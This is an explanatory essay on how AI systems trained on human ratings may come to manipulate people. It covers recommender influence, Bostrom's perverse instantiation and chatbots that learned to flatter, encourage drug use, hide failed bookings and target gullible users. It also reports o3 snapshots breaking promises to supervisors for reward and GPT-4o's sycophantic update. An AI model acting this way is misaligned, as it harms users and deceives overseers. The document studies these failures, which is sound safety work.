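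Final reward also does well here. A user disillusioned by clickbait gives the clickbait a 0, while a user who still trusts the recommender after seeing news gives the news a 2. In Carroll and colleagues' own analysis of the example, final reward also leads to ordinary news at every step. Final reward therefore protects against influence that makes people harder to please, but Bob's case goes wrong because the influence makes him easier to please.

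YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon can also make strategies that need many steps viable, and Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that gives up clickbait and learns to make its users addicted. As the horizon grows, the same kind of influence can even become the better choice and then stop being so. In one of their constructed cases, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9 on the third, falling by 1 on each step after that. The total reward from influence is higher than from leaving the person alone at horizons from 6 to 15 steps, and lower at all others.

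Developers may also misjudge the horizon they have chosen. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, picking the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. The developers release it, then retrain the predictor on the results. Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this cycle leads to the same behaviour as planning the whole session. The effective horizon is then as long as the period the metric covers. By the same reasoning, a system that chooses one reply at a time would have a three-week horizon if its metric were a satisfaction survey taken after three weeks.

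### Smiles and electrodes

The worry is older than this mathematics. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a failure he called *perverse instantiation*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, defines it as a case where the AI does what its makers asked, but the easiest ways to do it are destructive ones that nobody foresaw. John Danaher summarises the examples for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI with the goal of making people smile could tell jokes, but paralysing their faces into a permanent grin would be more efficient. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it can implant electrodes in their pleasure centres.

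Someone with a paralysed face may be miserable behind the smile, so the signal no longer matches how they feel. With the electrodes, the signal is accurate because the person really is happy. The final-reward objective leads to cases like the electrodes, where the judge answers sincerely.

Bostrom agrees that an AI this clever might know what its makers meant, but he argues that its goal would still be the one they wrote down. It would use its knowledge of their intentions only to pursue that goal, for instance by appearing obedient until they could no longer stop it. Danaher mentions critics who think this assumes an AI that pursues a stated goal literally, and he is himself unsure how seriously to take such remote possibilities. The critics have a point about goals stated in English, which present-day chatbots interpret quite sensibly. But when developers train a system on ratings, the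 number it receives during training is already the goal, so there is nothing to interpret.

### Fanatics and yes-men

If a system did change people in order to satisfy them, perhaps one could detect it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers a test in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He starts from the premise that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda could give a human being almost any set of values. He then describes a typical wrong way of telling an AI to satisfy human preferences. Let $U$ be a set of possible goals $u$, each of which assigns a number to outcomes. The AI is told to maximise each goal on condition that the human agrees to it:

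$$R=\sum_{u\in U}I_u\,u\qquad\text{where } I_u=1\text{ if the human agrees to maximise } u\text{, and }0\text{ otherwise}$$

The AI then does best if the human agrees to the goal that is easiest for the AI to score highly on. It might turn the human into what Armstrong calls an *engineered fanatic*, someone devoted to that one goal.

Armstrong noticed a way to detect when a system turns people into fanatics. The numbers in $u$ have no natural unit, and doubling them all does not change which outcomes $u$ ranks above others. The units therefore make no difference to an AI that cannot affect what the human agrees to, but they determine which goal yields the most reward for an AI that can. For example, if natural Bob's scores are multiplied by 20, to +200 and −2,000, he still wants exactly what he wanted before, but a final-reward system now gets 200 per step by leaving him alone and only 100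 by converting him. Whether Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist thus depends on the units used to record his opinions. The proposed test is to vary such arbitrary details and see whether the person ends up with different values. If so, something is wrong with the learning process.

The test fails because the AI can also turn the human into a *yes-man*, who agrees to anything the AI suggests, and then suggest whichever goal is easiest. This works for a wide range of units, so the human ends up as a yes-man under nearly all of them. The person's final state therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary details, just as it wouldn't if the AI had left the person alone. Armstrong concludes that the idea fails here. He mentions defining the human's preferences as what they would have been without the AI's interference, but says it isn't clear how to do so. Later proposals of that kind are among the attempts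 to put the judge out of the system's reach.

Yes-men are also the greater danger to a scheme based on later judgement, because they give top marks whatever happens. A fanatic can still give low marks, as influenced Bob does when he gives −100 as soon as the conspiracy theories stop. Silver and Sutton hoped that people's signs of concern or distress would show when a reward needed correcting, but a yes-man will never give such a sign.

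### What has to be true for the argument to apply

The arithmetic about Bob holds for the numbers given, but it describes a real system only if several conditions are met. The first is that the system can change the person. If no policy affects how someone's evaluations develop, no objective can create an influence incentive. A system can change someone without clever persuasion, however. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a human who cook together in Overcooked, a kitchen video game. The human comes to enjoy whichever job they do, and each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a human who likes delivering onions can get more enjoyment per soup than one who likes delivering plates. Under real-time or final reward, the robot does well by blocking the plates until the human gives up, starts carrying onions and comes to enjoy it.

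The system must also have some way to discover that changing the person would lead to a better judgement. A planning system needs a reasonably accurate forecast of how people change. If it wrongly predicted that Bob would always hate conspiracy theories, it would not try to change him. A system that learns by trial and error has to find the influence during training, which it cannot do if the influence takes more steps than a training episode lasts. Carroll and colleagues assume in the DR-MDP that the person's reward functions and the way they change are known, but developers would have to learn both from data. Better models of human psychology would help an assistant serve people well, but they would also remove one obstacle to this kind of influence.

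Whether a system acts on an influence incentive also depends on how hard it optimises. The definition of an influence incentive concerns optimal policies, which training never quite produces. The penalty that keeps an RLHF-trained chatbot close to its original model keeps it further from an optimal policy. A lightly optimised system may raise its score well enough through ordinary helpfulness. The argument for expecting a system to change people gets stronger as those easy gains run out, but it can't be used to predict when a given system would start.

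Finally, the system gains from changing a person only if the changed person would give higher rewards than the unchanged person would if served well. Bob's example rather favours influence, because the only alternative is to do nothing, which earns 10. A real recommender has thousands of other things to offer. If natural Bob would give 100 to a good documentary and could watch one at every step, showing him documentaries would earn as much as converting him, so the system would have no incentive to change him. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose numbers a person might plausibly give if asked, and that their examples are meant only to prove that such failures exist. The examples do prove this, but they don't show how often real situations resemble Bob's.

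The inaction baseline is hard to define for systems that cannot do nothing, and there are many of these. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction because a recommender based on users' upvotes would show it by default, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different default could change whether the same policy counts as influence.

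### Planning to change people, or learning to without a plan

A system can have an influence incentive, as Carroll and colleagues define it, without predicting what Bob will become and deciding to make him so. They give the example of a system whose only goal is to behave as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happens to shift people's values, the objective creates an influence incentive, though the system gains nothing from the shift. They contrast this with an older definition, under which an incentive exists only if the system could get a different score when also able to set the person's cognitive state directly. That definition excludes accidental side effects. The definition in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* is also broad, covering both influence that is useful to the system and influence that is a by-product of how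 it acts.

The case that matters most for chatbots lies between the deliberate plan and the pure accident. If a few of a chatbot's replies in training happen to flatter users or make their worries seem silly, higher ratings will make such replies more common. The chatbot doesn't have to predict how a reply will affect users, because they rate it after it has affected them, and their ratings already include that effect. Carroll and colleagues describe how RLHF could teach a model to win over its raters by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information.

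If a system plans its influence on the person, developers can look for the plan in its predictions, or build the system so that its calculations leave out its effect on the person. Several proposals do the latter, assuming that influence nobody aimed at is usually fairly harmless. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, and note that the researchers who stated the assumption formally found that it failed in their own simulated recommender. If training merely selected the behaviour, there may be no plan to find, and developers have to change what earns the reward. But selection can only strengthen influence that worked on somebody during training, whereas a good enough planner could invent a new kind after its release. Selected influence requires much less ability from the system than planned influence, so it is the natural place to look for evidence. Carroll (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation &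 Deception*, a talk about models trained to get users' thumbs-up, describes rare cases of such behaviour, and the next section examines experiments of this type.

### If Bob is glad, has anyone wronged him?

Influenced Bob is not unhappy, and nobody has tampered with his report. If asked, he would say that the system did him a favour. One could object that his approval is worthless as evidence because the system produced it. A yes-man would approve of anything, so his approval gives no information about what the system did to him. Influenced Bob at least still has opinions, but he got them from the process he is being asked to judge. Natural Bob, who had not yet been through that process, was firmly against it.

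Yet the same reasoning would rule out many changes that people value. Someone who learns to love opera, gives up drinking or changes their priorities in therapy also approves of the change after it has shaped their judgement. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the whole point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should aim to govern it responsibly.

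Carroll and colleagues compare Bob's case with a second one that has the same scores and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone, which she scores at +10, or nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100. Once she is energised, she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it. Many people would side with natural Bob over the conspiracy theorist, but with energised Diana over tired Diana. No rule based only on the scores and how they change can give both answers, so final reward treats Diana's exercise and Bob's conversion alike.

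Not everyone will accept both answers. Diana may have good reason to want an evening on the couch, and a trainer that overrides her is paternalistic even if she thanks it afterwards. Anyone who thinks that Bob has been wronged and Diana has not must appeal to something the scores don't measure, such as whether the person changed for good reasons or could have refused the change. These considerations are relevant to the separate question of which of a person's successive selves should be the judge.

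## Do systems trained on people's ratings already shape the ratings?

Training on ratings strengthens whatever pleases the rater, so a chatbot could learn to influence the rater without planning to. Studies since 2024 bear on three separate claims: that models flatter or deceive people, that people give high ratings to things that do them no good, and that a system has changed the standards by which people judge, as it changed Bob's. A shop's chatbot can lie to a customer and get a five, even though the cheated customer still wants the same television as before. Evidence of flattery or undeserved ratings therefore does not by itself show that a system has changed anyone's standards.

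### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Before this training, the chatbot behaved almost entirely safely in their tests. In each round, other language models played the users, talked with the chatbot and rated its replies. The researchers took the best-rated and worst-rated conversations as good and bad examples, adjusted the chatbot with an algorithm called KTO and started the next round. KTO needs only single conversations marked good or bad, whereas ordinary RLHF needs two answers to the same prompt.

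The researchers designed the simulated users so that bad behaviour could please them, in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as going back to drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip or a table | Hearing nothing about the failure of the booking tool | Claim success, cast doubt on the plan or carry on as if nothing had failed |
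| Advice on a risky step | Having taken the step and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers, so that more users took the step |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a chef who had promised his wife to stay clean after an overdose asked about taking a little heroin before a critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea.

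The conversations about a risky step come closest to the final-reward objective, because the simulated user acts and then keeps rating the chatbot. In one, a transplant patient wonders whether to skip a day of the drug that keeps their body from rejecting the organ. The chatbot tells them to trust their gut. The patient skips the drug, feels liberated, and rates the chatbot's next replies while in a good mood. Asking for ratings after the action doesn't help, because the patient still gives them before any damage to the organ. Williams and colleagues scripted the pleasant aftermath and call this set-up unrealistic. Their experiment shows what training does if users react this way, but doesn't estimate how many would.

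In a variant of the therapy conversations, only some users rewarded bad advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user. Some profiles described independent people, whose simulated ratings favoured good advice. Others implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users gave high ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage such behaviour in them while treating the great majority properly.

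In one example, the researchers gave a trained model two profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and wife. The profiles differed only in his character traits. When the profile described Mateo as open to feedback, the model praised him for admitting the harm his anger did. When it said he thought the model's advice was infallible, the model told him that his wife should be more submissive.

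Such a small group is enough because treating it differently still raises the average rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users are gullible and rate encouragement +1 and good advice −1, while everyone else does the opposite. Giving everyone good advice then averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while giving each group the response it prefers averages 1. The gain is small, but training will favour it as long as something in the conversation indicates which group a user belongs to. The profiles in the experiment indicated this plainly, though a real user's chat history might do so less clearly.

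The researchers tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it made the chatbot look safer. On one sycophancy benchmark, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.14, the therapy-trained model 0.21, and the therapy-trained model with added safety examples 0.06. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored 0.13, so this benchmark would not have detected the targeting either.

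They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead. For example, one user worried that subtitles at a film festival might be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot didn't mention it, but agreed about the subtitles and suggested trying a shorter film first.

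These experiments show that training on ratings can produce flattery and deception. The ratings also diverged from what was good for people, but only because the researchers designed the simulated users to rate that way. The experiments can't show that anyone's standards changed, since each simulated user is a language model following fixed instructions on how to rate.

### Models that side with their grader

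A chatbot can learn to flatter without representing who scores it. A model that did represent its scorer could work out what would be rewarded in situations it had never met in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning produces such models. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Their grader is a program that scores code, so the study involves no human ratings.

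They examined four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and left out safety training. A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the users and the grader want the same thing. The researchers therefore planted false beliefs that set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a snapshot on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

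$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $p$ is how often the first copy writes in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, and $q$ is how often the second copy writes in that same style, which its documents attribute to the users. A positive $\Delta$ means the model uses the style more often when it is attributed to the grader than when it is attributed to the users. The logarithms keep $\Delta$ sensitive to changes in $p$ and $q$ near 0 or 1. In other pairs of copies, another party replaced the users.

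The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew between the early and late snapshots whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either group against an invented European law. So the increase wasn't just a growing responsiveness to any authority the documents described. The increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others, and the researchers don't know why.

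A second version of the experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader who rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who demand honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders demand that the task be finished by any means.

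| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap, measured by $\Delta$, grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The late snapshot had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that honesty earns reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also found that training a model to cheat on tests made it more reward-seeking. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

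The broken promises are a case of a model deceiving its supervisor to get a better score. But a program that checks code has no standards for a model to change. The researchers also invented the conflict between the grader and the developers, so the study does not measure benefit to any real person. It is relevant to later judgement because it concerns what the model aims at. If developers rewarded a model like the late snapshot based on a person's final verdict, the model might try to obtain a good verdict by any means it could find. Planned influence would then be more likely than if training had only strengthened a few flattering habits.

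### GPT-4o in April 2025

The closest real counterpart to the simulated thumbs-up experiments is an update to the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and also made changes related to memory and fresher data.

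OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably added to the effect, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment. Since it made several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ratings.

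OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the new version because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. It then watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

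The episode is good evidence that a widely used model became sycophantic and that ratings in a short trial failed to reveal it. OpenAI gives no measurement of how the update affected users, so the claim that they approved of responses that weren't good for them rests on the company's own view of the behaviour. OpenAI also reports nothing about whether users' standards changed, which would have been hard to detect in a few days.

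*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because he doubts that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The two views are compatible, because a complaint can identify a failure even if approval is poor evidence of success.

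### What the companies now aim at

OpenAI's first explanation of the episode resembles the argument for using later judgement. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025; reproduced in a post of the same title on the company's forum), OpenAI says that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promises to use training and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. In a longer account, OpenAI added that it would test for sycophancy before releases and could block a release for bad behaviour even if users in a trial liked the model. These measures add checks on early ratings but don't replace them with later ones.

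Both companies also publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing it gives people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and states that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". According to *Who's in Charge?*, developers now often generate training examples from such documents, though human feedback is still central.

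A written standard can require a model to do what a user would endorse on reflection, even if something else would please the user more now. Someone still has to work out what the user would endorse. If the model does this when it applies the standard, the endorsement is a prediction that no user ever confirms, like the verdict Christiano imagined a person reaching after very long thought. Such standards describe intended behaviour, so evidence of what models actually do has to come from their conversations.

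### Ratings of real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. It looks for conversations that distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. Transcripts seldom show what a user's values are, so the paper mostly measures the potential for these effects. For example, someone who regularly asks Claude whether they are a good person is handing over a value judgement, even if Claude's verdict matches the one they would have reached alone.

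Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent had at least a moderate potential for one of the three distortions. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations. Over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

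To measure approval, the researchers used the separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with at least a moderate potential for any of the distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, but those in which users had already acted against their own values did not. Users seem to like being told what to do before they act on it, but not afterwards.

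The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody rated the same advice twice. The two groups contain different conversations, mostly on different topics. The researchers also identified harmful actions partly by expressions of regret, so the low ratings in that group partly reflect how they selected it. They could see regret only if a user returned to the same conversation to express it.

Users who had taken on false beliefs are a harder case for later judgement. Some had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most of them still expressed belief rather than regret, which fits the high ratings such conversations got. Asking these users again later will not help unless they have found out in the meantime that they were wrong.

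These ratings therefore depart from people's good, at least where beliefs are plainly false, and the transcripts contain plenty of flattery. The researchers also looked for changed standards, under the category of distorted value judgements, but found no actual case in the 1.5 million conversations. They warn that some may still have occurred, since their method depends on users recognising the harm. Someone like Bob, whose values had really changed, would have nothing to regret, so the method is least able to detect influence that has fully succeeded.

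The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They selected 360 invented situations likely to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used the reward model to pick the best of *N* replies, where a larger *N* means optimising harder for the model's score. The share of replies that took over the user's judgement hardly changed as *N* grew. Optimising for the score therefore neither encouraged such replies, which users seemed to like, nor discouraged them. The researchers note that their method of classifying the replies was noisy.

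Among the rated conversations, those with potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. New models may have caused the increase, but people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence about the effects of training.

### Flattering advice about a quarrel

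An experiment can avoid most of these problems by giving similar people different advice at random. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States.

The researchers first measured how sycophantic existing models are. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all of the chosen posts, the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Eleven leading models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. When given statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time. These percentages leave out replies that took no clear position.

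In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the writer of such a post and read a reply that either approved of the writer's actions or said the writer was in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight exchanges. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the chatbots' instructions. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The table gives the estimated effect of the approving reply compared with the disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

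| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict, tone of reply also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, supposed author also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

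Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a letter to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but the reply influenced their view of the conflict just as much.

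The experiments have no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. The results so far as they go measure the difference between approval and condemnation. Some of the effect may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. This doubt may have been justified in the imagined conflicts but unfair in the real ones, where nobody established who was at fault and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The gap between rating and benefit is therefore clearest in the imagined conflicts, where the forum's verdict provides a standard, though only that of one online community.

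These are the strongest results here on people changing their judgement and then rewarding the chatbot that changed it. However, the chatbot changed each person's view of one quarrel. That view is part of their cognitive state $\theta$, as Carroll and colleagues broadly define it, but it can change while the person's standards stay the same. Someone may still believe that people who behave badly should apologise, but conclude that they themselves behaved well. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which fits this explanation. Participants also answered immediately, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. A later section discusses controlled studies of opinion change, where it is also hard to tell a new belief from a new standard.

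People who have just become surer that they were right will naturally think well of the reply that told them so, and waiting might not fix this problem with the quality ratings. If their conviction lasts, they may give the reply the same rating a month later, even if a friend has stopped calling, because they now blame the friend. A later rating would be more informative if losing the friend made them reconsider. Cheng and colleagues did not follow up with participants to see which happens.

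They also did not train any model on the ratings, though they think training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. None of these studies trained a model on delayed ratings from real people. RLHS simulated the aftermath for its training and used real shoppers only to test the result, while Luettgau and colleagues collected real answers after two to three weeks but did not train a model on them. *Who's in Charge?* lists learning from users' long-term outcomes as future work. To detect a case like Bob's, a study of this kind would need a control group and a record of what people wanted before they first talked to the system.

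## How reliable is a report of satisfaction that nobody has tampered with?

Even an assistant that never flattered or changed anyone would get its reward from a self-report, and people can honestly misjudge how satisfied they are. Like a bathroom scale, a self-report can go wrong in two ways. If the scale reads a kilo too high on some days and a kilo too low on others, the errors cancel out over thousands of readings. But if it always reads lower when someone stands on its left edge, that error doesn't cancel out, and a system rewarded for low readings would learn to steer people to the left edge.

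Psychologists distinguish two things that a report of satisfaction could measure. *Experienced satisfaction* is how good or bad each moment feels as it happens, and researchers measure it by asking people repeatedly during the experience. *Remembered satisfaction* is the overall evaluation a person gives afterwards. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) points out that the person has to recall the experience and then evaluate it, and either step can go wrong. Someone judging three months of coaching has to rely on memory, because they can't look at it the way they could look at a television.

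### Ninety seconds in cold water

Kahneman and colleagues put 32 male students through two painful trials. In the short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C. Most students found the extra 30 seconds still unpleasant, but clearly less so. The students expected a third trial, which never took place, and the researchers asked them which of the first two they wanted to repeat.

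Of the 32 students, 22 (69 per cent) chose the long trial. Anyone who wanted as little pain as possible would have chosen the short one, because the long trial included all the same pain and then some more. The choice depended on whether the ending had felt better. During the trials, the students had turned a dial to show their discomfort. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

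On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, although 15 of them saw no difference or thought the shorter trial was the longer one. They mostly had the information but did not use it. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

Kahneman and colleagues think the students made a mistake, though one could argue in their defence that a better memory is worth 30 seconds of cool water. No student mentioned any advantage of the long trial, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep his hand in the water.

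Their explanation is that people judge an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last one (the *peak-end rule*), and that its length hardly affects the judgement (*duration neglect*). In an earlier study, people saw series of discomfort ratings, one for every five minutes of somebody else's unpleasant experience. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less bad than 2-5-8, though it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The extra rating lowers the average of peak and end from 8 to 6, which fits their judgement, but raises the total discomfort from 15 to 19.

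### How much do the best and last moments count?

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from studies of the peak-end rule. The peak and end of an experience had a correlation of 0.58 with people's later evaluation of it, which is large for psychology, while its duration had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted the later evaluation about as well as the peak and end did. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a mentally demanding task, the average, peak and end each helped predict people's later ratings, while the total did not.

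Pleasant weeks tend to have pleasant high points and pleasant endings, so a study has to separate these from the average to find out whether memory distorts anything. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, did this for everyday life. Over four weeks, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland reported several times a day how they felt. Afterwards, all of them rated how happy they were in general, and some also answered one of two more specific questions. The table shows how strongly each answer depended on the average of the daily reports, the best single report and the last one. A weight of 0.5 means the answer rises by half a standard deviation when one of these three quantities rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same.

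| What people rated afterwards | Average report | Best report | Last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| How happy they are in general | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| How they had felt over the past four weeks | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| What their average report had been | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The average is the strongest predictor in every row. For general happiness, adding the best and last reports to the average raised the share of variation explained only from 46 to 48 per cent. The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked people to estimate their average report, the weights of the best and last single reports were too small to distinguish from zero, though the best day and the best week still had some effect. Some earlier studies of daily life also found no peak or end effect once they took the average into account, though most of those studies were small.

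The cold-water result therefore doesn't carry over unchanged to an assistant that someone uses for months. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the conditions under which the rule holds. The rule works best for intense episodes with a clear end, such as a medical procedure. For holidays of 2 to 16 days, the average day predicted remembered happiness best. *From Experience to Memory* tested the rule on complex and varied experiences and also found that the average did better. Duration matters somewhat more when something draws attention to it.

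The effect of peaks and ends also fades with time. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that, somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, people begin to rely less on their memory of it and more on what they know about events of that kind. Waiting longer to ask reduces one distortion but may introduce another, because a user who answers after two months may partly be reporting their general opinion of chatbots.

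### Ten moments

Training an assistant on biased reports of satisfaction can lead it to choose the worse experience for its user. Suppose it can give the user one of two sessions, each lasting ten moments. In session A, every moment feels like a 6 out of 10, so the average is 6. In session B, eight moments feel like a 4 and the last two like a 9, so the average is (32 + 18)/10 = 5. If the user's report followed the peak-end rule exactly, averaging the most intense moment and the last one, A would score 6 and B would score 9. A system trained on the report would choose B.

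Real reports seem to mix the average with the peak and end. Let $m$ be the average of the moments, $q$ the average of the peak and the end, and $w$ the weight that the report gives to $q$:

$$\text{report}=(1-w)\,m+w\,q$$

Session A still scores 6, because all its moments are alike. Session B scores $5(1-w)+9w=5+4w$, which is more than 6 when $w$ exceeds one quarter. A report that gives 70 per cent of the weight to the average and 30 per cent to the peak and end therefore still leads to the wrong choice.

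With a smaller $w$, the system would choose A over B, but it could look for a less extreme version of B. Nine moments at 5.6 followed by one at 9 average 5.94, slightly less than A. With $w=0.1$, the report is about 6.25, so this session beats A as well. The damage has a limit, however. A system that maximises the report will prefer a session B to a session A only if

$$m_A-m_B<\frac{w}{1-w}\,(q_B-q_A)$$

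If A is at 6 on a scale that ends at 10, $q_B-q_A$ cannot be more than 4. The user can then lose at most 0.44 points of average experience if $w$ is 0.1, 1.33 if it is 0.25, and 4 if it is 0.5. None of the studies above estimated $w$ in this form. Scharbert and colleagues' results suggest that it is small for a carefully worded question about ordinary weeks, while the cold-water choices suggest that it can be large for short, painful episodes.

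The example keeps the length of the sessions fixed. If the assistant can also change the length, the bound no longer protects the user, because the average doesn't depend on duration any more than the peak and end do. An assistant that takes two hours instead of one to complete a dull form scores almost as well under this formula, as long as the second hour is no duller than the first. A real user might well notice the extra time, since waiting for a form tends to draw attention to it.

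Outside training, few sessions would look like B. Comparing two ordinary assistants by their users' reports would usually rank them correctly, because better sessions also tend to end better. Training on the reports makes sessions like B common. The assistant might do the routine work indifferently and save a pleasant surprise for just before the survey. It can do this without changing how anyone evaluates anything.

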